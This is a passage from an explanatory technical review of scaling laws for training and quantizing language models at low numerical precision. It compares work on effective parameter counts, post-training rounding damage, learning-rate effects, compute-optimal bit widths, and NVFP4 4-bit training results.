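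Kumar and colleagues simulated all the rounding on ordinary hardware, and only in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions. They kept the backward pass in high precision, whereas real low-precision training rounds both. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, measured the effect of rounding each pass in a 430-million-parameter model. Rounding only the forward pass to NVFP4, a 4-bit format, raised the loss by 0.9 to 1.2%, depending on the technique, and rounding only the backward pass raised it by 0.3 to 0.7%. This suggests that Kumar and colleagues simulated the more harmful rounding, but that their law probably understates the harm from rounding both passes.

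Kim and colleagues also argue that some of the damage can't be expressed as missing parameters, because extra parameters could always make up for those, while some rounding error remains however large the model or dataset. They give a toy example with one weight θ, a loss of (θ − ¼)², and a forward pass that rounds θ to a whole number. The best rounded weight is 0. Training keeps an unrounded copy of θ but computes each gradient at the rounded value. If θ starts at ½, it rounds to 1, and the first step lowers θ. It then rounds to 0 for three steps, which raise θ back to ½, and the cycle repeats. Smaller steps don't help, and the average loss stays ⅛ above the lowest loss a rounded weight can reach. This resembles the accuracy floor of low-precision SGD, except that here the stored weight isn't rounded.

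Their law has effective counts for both parameters and data, plus a constant error for each pass. On held-out runs, its mean squared error was up to 11 times lower than that of Quartet, an earlier law without the constant errors. They didn't run this comparison against the law of Kumar and colleagues. Dropping the forward-pass constant from their law tripled its mean squared error. But their largest model had only 0.9 billion parameters, so these runs can't show whether the constant error persists at the scale of commercial models.

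### Quantization-aware training

Some of the 465 runs rounded only the weights, which is called quantization-aware training. It doesn't reduce the compute needed for training, because current GPUs require both inputs of a matrix multiplication to be in the same format, so the program still has to do the arithmetic in high precision. Its purpose is to let the weights adapt to rounding, so that the finished model takes less memory and runs faster.

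On the effective-parameter view, the loss added by rounding the weights is A·(N_eff^(−α) − N^(−α)). The amount of training data, D, does not appear in it, so training on more text should not change the added loss. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*. In 268 runs with 4-bit rounding, going from 10 to 100 billion tokens raised the added loss by 43% on average when they rounded only weights, and by 22% when they rounded activations too. Their fitted formula, in which the added loss grows with the data, missed the measured values by 5.2% for weights alone, compared with 19.3% for the effective-parameter form. With activations included, the errors were 4.7% and 8.5%. This is a real defect in the 2024 law, though the effect of data is modest, because the penalty is small and grows far more slowly than the number of tokens.

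In *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, Dremov, Grangier and colleagues (2025) point out that the newer formula also has a flaw, because its penalty, and therefore the predicted loss, grows without limit as training data increases. They also note that developers usually train in full precision (here 16-bit) first and switch to rounded weights near the end, which neither law covers. In their experiments, with models of 86 million to 2.2 billion parameters, the best share of training to spend on rounded weights was about e^(−6.73/ln S), where S is the number of training tokens per byte of rounded weights. For a 4-bit model, this comes to 16% at 20 tokens per parameter and 41% at 1,000, whereas an earlier rule of thumb was a flat 10%. In the extreme case of 1-bit weights, using the best share reached the same loss as the 10% rule with about half the compute.

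The effective parameter count is still used despite these objections. *1-Bit Wonder (2026)* bases its own scaling law on it and measures precision as the average number of bits per weight.

### Rounding a finished model

The cheapest way to get a low-precision model is to train it normally and round the weights at the end, which is post-training quantization. Kumar and colleagues did this to their 16-bit models and found that the added loss follows

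δ_PTQ = C · (D^γ_D / N^γ_N) · e^(−P/γ_post)

where P is the number of bits after rounding. (This δ is an increase in loss and has nothing to do with the quantization gap.) The fitted values are 0.51 for γ_D, 0.34 for γ_N and 0.59 for γ_post. Removing one bit therefore multiplies the damage by about 5.4. Ten times as many training tokens multiply it by 3.2, and ten times as many parameters divide it by 2.2. The fit has an R² of 0.97, though on the same points that the researchers used to fit it.

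"Scaling Laws for Precision" describes the damage from rounding as depending roughly on the ratio of tokens to parameters. The exponents on tokens and parameters aren't quite equal, so making both the model and the dataset ten times larger leaves the ratio unchanged but raises the predicted damage by about 45%.

More training still improves the unrounded model, but by less and less, while the damage from rounding keeps growing. At some point an extra token does more harm than good. To find it, one sets the gain from a little more data equal to the added damage, which gives

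D_crit = (βB·N^γ_N·e^(P/γ_post) / (γ_D·C))^(1/(γ_D + β))

The published constants and the offset for this fit put the turning point for the 30-million-parameter model at roughly 5 billion tokens for 3-bit weights, 29 billion for 4-bit weights, and about 25 trillion for 8-bit weights. The 8-bit figure is more than 800,000 tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues say that the harmful amount of data is unreasonably large at common precisions such as 8-bit. They expect the effect to become noticeable at around 5 bits, in models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter.

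The pattern held for all three rounding methods they tried. Their main method was GPTQ, which rounds some of the weights and adjusts the rest to compensate. The other two were AWQ, which is also sophisticated, and plain rounding to the nearest value.

Models trained in low precision degrade less when rounded further after training. Their smaller effective parameter count makes them more fragile, since N_eff replaces N in the formula for δ_PTQ, but training has also pushed their weights towards values that tolerate rounding, and this second effect is larger. For the weights, the researchers model it with an extra factor, 1 − e^(−C_w(P_w − P)), which is zero when the final precision P equals the training precision P_w and rises quickly as P falls. With C_w = 1, a value they use for illustration, rounding to one bit below the training precision does 63% of the full damage, and rounding to four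 bits below does 98%. The protection is therefore small unless the two precisions are close. The combined law, which covers rounding both during and after training, had an R² of 0.90 on more than 1,000 rounded models.

Independent work the same month reached much the same result on larger models. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, studied over 1,500 rounded versions of checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from the open Pythia models, which have 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In their fit, damage grows as D^0.53, almost the same exponent as in the other paper, and going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the damage by 4.9. They projected that rounding to 4 bits would add 0.2 to the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 17 trillion tokens, and that 2-bit and 3-bit rounding would severely damage models trained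 on 100 trillion. Those are long extrapolations, since the Pythia checkpoints in the study stop at 206 billion tokens.

### Is it the data or the learning rate?

The learning rate, or step size, may confound the results of both papers, because it usually shrinks towards the end of a language model's training run. In a series of checkpoints from one run, the later ones have seen more data but were also saved at a lower learning rate. Kumar and colleagues avoided that problem by using separate runs of different lengths, but a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates.

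Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, separated the two. They rounded checkpoints from six open training efforts, with models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. The clearest evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens and then lowered it. The damage from 4-bit rounding rose at first, stayed roughly flat for most of that stretch, and rose sharply once the learning rate began to fall. The plateau lasted past 3,000 tokens per parameter, far more than in any of the 2024 experiments.

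They also trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate at different points between roughly 10 and 100 billion tokens. Rounding did about the same damage each time. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with its original schedule, in which the rate falls gradually along a cosine curve, the damage again grew with the amount of training data. With the constant-then-falling schedule, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter one.

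Kumar and colleagues also tried a different schedule, on their smallest model only, and the effect persisted. But that schedule lowered the learning rate linearly, so it couldn't have exposed the problem. The critics have better evidence on the cause, and it suggests that data alone doesn't produce most of the damage. The original warning still applies to developers who use a cosine schedule and round to 3 or 4 bits. They can't simply skip the decay, because it gives the unrounded model its last large improvement.

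The likely mechanism is curvature. Rounding moves the weights a short distance, and the loss rises more if they sit in a narrow valley than in a wide one. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured the curvature during training and found that it jumped as the learning rate fell. Lower learning rates left the rounded weights closer to the originals, yet the loss rose more. (Kumar and colleagues had also suggested rising curvature as an explanation, in an appendix they label speculative.)

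If so, developers may be able to avoid part of the damage by averaging weights, as SWALP does. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and averaged recent checkpoints. In full precision the average was worse than models with a lowered learning rate, but after 3-bit rounding it was better than all of them. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, explain why the best average depends on the number of bits. Averaging over a long stretch cancels more of the random noise in the weights but includes older, less trained versions of the model. The coarser the rounding, the more reducing noise matters relative to using recent weights. In a 125-million-parameter model, the ranking of an equal average and one weighted towards recent checkpoints reversed between 4-bit and 2-bit rounding. The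 largest model they tested had 1.3 billion parameters.

Loss also doesn't fully measure the harm, and neither 2024 law predicts how well a rounded model does at tasks. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models (2026)* compares 76 rounded models from five families on 11 benchmarks. At the same number of bits, some models kept nearly all their ability and others lost much of it, depending on the model's size, the rounding method and the type of task.

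## Which precision makes training cheapest, and by how much

Rounding makes each multiplication in training cheaper, but it also lowers the effective parameter count, so a model has to be larger to reach the same loss. To find the precision that best balances the two, Kumar and colleagues extended the standard estimate of training cost. Each token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so a run with N parameters and D tokens takes about 6ND operations. They assumed that the cost of an operation is proportional to its number of bits, P, with 16-bit training as the baseline:

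C = (6/16)·N·D·P

The weights, activations and attention cache all have the same P here.

### The case for 7 or 8 bits

Let f(P) be the share of a model's parameters that survives rounding everything to P bits. Under the scaling law, two runs reach the same loss if they have the same amount of data and the same effective parameter count, N·f(P). To keep that count at some value M, a model needs M/f(P) parameters, which makes the cost

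C = (6/16)·M·D·P/f(P)

Precision affects only the last factor, so the best P is the one that minimizes P/f(P), whatever M and D are. A developer with a bigger budget should therefore use a larger model and more data, and keep the number of bits the same.

The table works this out from the constants that Kumar and colleagues published.

| Bits | Effective share f(P) | Parameters needed for equal loss (16-bit = 1) | Cost for equal loss (16-bit = 1) |
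|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.19 | 5.2 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 2.3 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.3 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

An 8-bit model needs 20% more parameters to match a 16-bit one, but each parameter takes half as much compute to train, so the total is 60% of the 16-bit compute. A 4-bit model takes a quarter as much compute per parameter but needs 5.2 times as many parameters, so the total is 130%. These figures come from arithmetic on the published constants, which are specific to one setup.

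The table includes the fitted offsets n, which turn each exponential into e^(−P/γ + n). Without the offsets, and with a single average γ, the optimum would be about 3.7 bits, whereas the paper reports 7 to 8. Ré and his co-authors concluded that 16-bit training may be wasteful, and that efforts to go below 4 bits may be too.

They also considered developers who have to train at low precision, and recommend adding parameters before data. With the constants above and the same budget as a 16-bit run, the best 8-bit run has 1.55 times as many parameters and 1.29 times as many tokens, while the best 4-bit run has 4.6 times as many parameters but 12% fewer tokens. They advise cutting data whenever precision falls, but their formula for the best amount of data seems to be missing a factor of 1/P. With that factor restored, the best amount rises as precision falls to about 7 bits, and decreases only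 below that.

If the model's size is fixed, extra compute can go only into data or bits. Each added token helps less than the one before, so adding bits eventually helps more than adding data, and the best precision grows with the logarithm of the compute budget. With the paper's constants, the best precision is about 9.5 bits at 100 tokens per parameter and nearly 14 bits at 2,000, the ratio for Llama 3 8B. A footnote in the paper weakens this result. A model with twice as many parameters in 8 bits costs about as much to run as the 16-bit original, and its effective parameter count is about two-thirds higher. A developer who cares about running costs would do better to change the model's size.

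### How far the cost model can be trusted

Kumar and colleagues checked the optimum with their floating-point runs, which used from 4 to 32 bits. They chose the model sizes so that every run used the same compute according to their formula. The loss was lowest near 7 or 8 bits. This supports their predictions about loss, but it can't test the compute formula, because the rounding was simulated and lower precision didn't actually save any compute. They also concede that halving the bits usually saves less than half the compute.

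The table shows that to cost less than a 16-bit run, an 8-bit run only has to process each parameter more than 1.2 times as fast, while a 4-bit run has to be more than 5.2 times as fast. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports that NVIDIA's GB200 chips multiply 4-bit numbers at up to 4 times the 16-bit rate and its GB300 chips at up to 6 times. With these constants, even at peak speed, 4-bit training would cost more than 16-bit training on the GB200 and only slightly less on the GB300.

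### Better rounding moves the optimum

The share f(P) depends on the rounding method as well as the number of bits. Kumar and colleagues set the spacing of their grid by the largest value in each group of numbers, so one outlier can erase most of the information in a layer. If the largest of a layer's activations is 70 and the 4-bit grid runs from −7 to 7, the spacing is 10, and every activation between −5 and 5 becomes zero.

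*QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces this damage in three steps. It first applies the same Hadamard transform to weights and activations, which leaves their product unchanged apart from rounding. The transform adds and subtracts the values in fixed patterns, which spreads each outlier over many numbers. The transformed values roughly follow a bell curve, so the method then uses the grid spacing with the smallest average squared error for that curve, even if it cuts off a few extreme values. Finally, in the backward pass, it ignores gradients for values that rounding moved too far.

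With QuEST, the effective share at 4 bits was 0.70 for weights and activations together, compared with 0.23 using the constants of Kumar and colleagues. QuEST's share was 0.43 at 3 bits and about 1 at 8 bits, so the ratio of bits to effective share, P/f(P), was smallest at 4 bits.

This optimum is for running the model. QuEST does its backward pass in 16 bits, which accounts for about two-thirds of the training operations. If a 4-bit forward pass takes a quarter as much compute as a 16-bit one, training takes 75% as much compute per parameter as it does in 16 bits. Dividing 0.75 by 0.70 gives 1.07, so training to equal loss would take about 7% more compute than in 16 bits. The models in the study had at most 800 million parameters.

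The best precision is even lower when the memory available for the finished model is fixed. *1-Bit Wonder* reports that 1-bit weights did best under this limit on tasks that involve generating text. It compares a 4-billion-parameter model in 16 bits with a 12-billion-parameter model in 4 bits and a 31-billion-parameter model in 1 bit. These results are better evidence than the paper's scaling law, which also favours the fewest bits but would do so whatever value of γ was fitted, because (1 − e^(−P/γ))/P always falls as P rises. Training the 31-billion-parameter model takes nearly eight times as much compute per token as training the 4-billion one.

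### Whether larger runs need more bits

4-bit formats make training itself cheaper only if the backward pass uses them too. *Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does all the multiplications in a model's linear layers in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. In the paper's scaling law, rounding in the forward pass reduces the effective number of parameters, and rounding in the backward pass reduces the effective amount of data. A method can therefore make up for its rounding errors by using the time it saves to train a larger model on more text.

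They compared 4 and 8 bits under limits on the compute used for training and for a forward pass. If speed is inversely proportional to the number of bits, training with 4 bits in the forward pass alone is 1.2 times as fast as training in 8 bits. Using 4 bits in the backward pass alone makes it 1.5 times as fast, and using them in both passes doubles the speed. According to the law, 4 bits might have been the better choice for models like Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. That is a long extrapolation, since the main experiments used models of 30 to 200 million parameters. The researchers trained models of up to about 7 billion parameters only to check that training was stable.

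*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the best precision rises with the compute budget, though it stays between 4 and 8 bits over a wide range of budgets. Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the best precision doesn't depend on the budget.

Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the constant errors in their law. As a run grows, the other losses shrink, so these errors eventually matter more than the compute that rounding saves. If 8-bit training is 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit training and 4-bit training is 3 times as fast, as they assumed, the forward pass should switch from 4 to 8 bits at a budget of around 10²⁰ operations, counted as 16-bit equivalents, and the backward pass at around 5 × 10²². The backward pass can stay in 4 bits up to a larger budget because it contains twice as many operations and the constant error from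 rounding it is about half as large.

The higher switching point is more than 200 times the size of any run they fitted. They also found that keeping half of a model's blocks in 8 bits during the backward pass left 33% of the extra loss if these were the first and last blocks, but 71% if they were the middle ones. The choice of blocks made little difference in the forward pass.

### 8-bit and 4-bit training in practice

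8-bit floating-point training is already common. Castro and colleagues partly credit it for the efficiency of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor that reuses the company's 8-bit training framework and adds 4-bit rounding after pretraining. At that stage, the program rounds some of the weights to 4 bits, then converts them back to 8 bits for the arithmetic without further loss of precision. The rounding is meant to speed up the finished model, but it also helps with reinforcement learning, where the model generates a lot of text using the 4-bit weights directly.

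NVIDIA has gone down to 4 bits with NVFP4. A 4-bit floating-point number can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. NVFP4 gives each block of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, so an outlier can reduce precision only within its own block. Including the scale factors, this takes about 4.5 bits per number. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 and restricts the scale factors to powers of two.

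*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* compares 4-bit and 8-bit training of a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. About 16% of the 4-bit model's linear layers stayed in 16 bits. Its loss was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit model's for most of the run, but the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% as the learning rate fell. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. On coding tasks, the 4-bit model averaged 56.7%, compared with 59.5% for the 8-bit model.

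Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best parts of several 4-bit methods and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The final loss was less than 1.2% above that of 16-bit training for an 8-billion-parameter model, and less than 0.81% above it for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. Both models kept the last 15% of their layers in 16 bits. When the researchers rounded every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model to 4 bits, training diverged after about 300 billion tokens.

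They also found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. This is a problem for the scaling laws, which are based mostly on shorter runs. The longest runs by Kim and colleagues used 36 billion tokens.

The largest test is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model that uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token. NVIDIA pretrained it in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens, keeping the last 15% of the network and several sensitive parts, such as the attention projections, in higher precision. Because a full 16-bit run for comparison would have been very expensive, NVIDIA branched off from the main run at three points and continued in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the loss in these branches. Training became unstable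 late in the run, and switching to 16 bits did not fix it, so rounding was probably not sustaining the instability.

This run was dozens of times larger than the budget at which Kim and colleagues would have switched entirely to 8 bits. The small gap suggests their constant error may be too pessimistic for large models. But the test isn't clean, because NVIDIA protected the sensitive layers and the short 16-bit branches may not recover everything a full 16-bit run would have gained.

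### From faster multiplication to a cheaper run

Most of the large speedups in this field are for matrix multiplication alone. The Quartet program runs linear layers almost twice as fast as 8-bit code on one NVIDIA graphics card. Castro and colleagues also summarize earlier results for whole training runs, where the speedups are smaller. One 4-bit method made individual matrix multiplications 2.2 times as fast, compared with a theoretical 4 times, and made training up to 35% faster. Two 8-bit methods sped up training by 13–25% and about 40%.

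Operations other than matrix multiplication limit the speedup from 4-bit arithmetic. Suppose matrix multiplications take 80% of the time in a 16-bit run, and 4-bit arithmetic makes them 4 times as fast. The whole run is then 2.5 times as fast. If 15% of the multiplications stay in 16 bits, the run is only about twice as fast. Even on a chip that does 4-bit arithmetic at 6 times the 16-bit rate, that run would be only 2.3 times as fast. NVIDIA's method also keeps the master weights, the accumulated gradients and the optimizer's running averages in 32 bits, so the memory needed for training shrinks much less than the drop from 16 bits to 4 suggests.

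*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) notes that earlier NVFP4 work simulated the format, while the Nemotron 3 models use real 4-bit multiplication. The earlier results therefore show how 4-bit training affects accuracy, but not how much time it saves.

Any remaining gap in loss also offsets some of the speedup, because closing it takes more tokens. When NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, the loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with 16-bit training, and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. At that rate, NVFP4 would need roughly 60% more tokens to match 16-bit training, and probably more, since each further improvement takes more data than the last. NVFP4 would therefore have to train at least 1.6 times as fast as 16-bit to save any time at equal loss. A developer who cares only about benchmark scores might accept the gap and keep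 the whole speedup.

The cost of training also depends on the price of the hardware. If a chip with 4-bit support trains a model twice as fast but costs 60% more per hour, training costs only 20% less. Electricity use should fall too, as Castro and colleagues report that going from 8-bit to 4-bit multiplication on NVIDIA's B200 chip cuts energy use roughly in half. But if a 4-bit run diverges after 300 billion tokens, as the fully rounded model did, the developer has to pay to repeat some of the training, and a short trial would not have revealed the problem.
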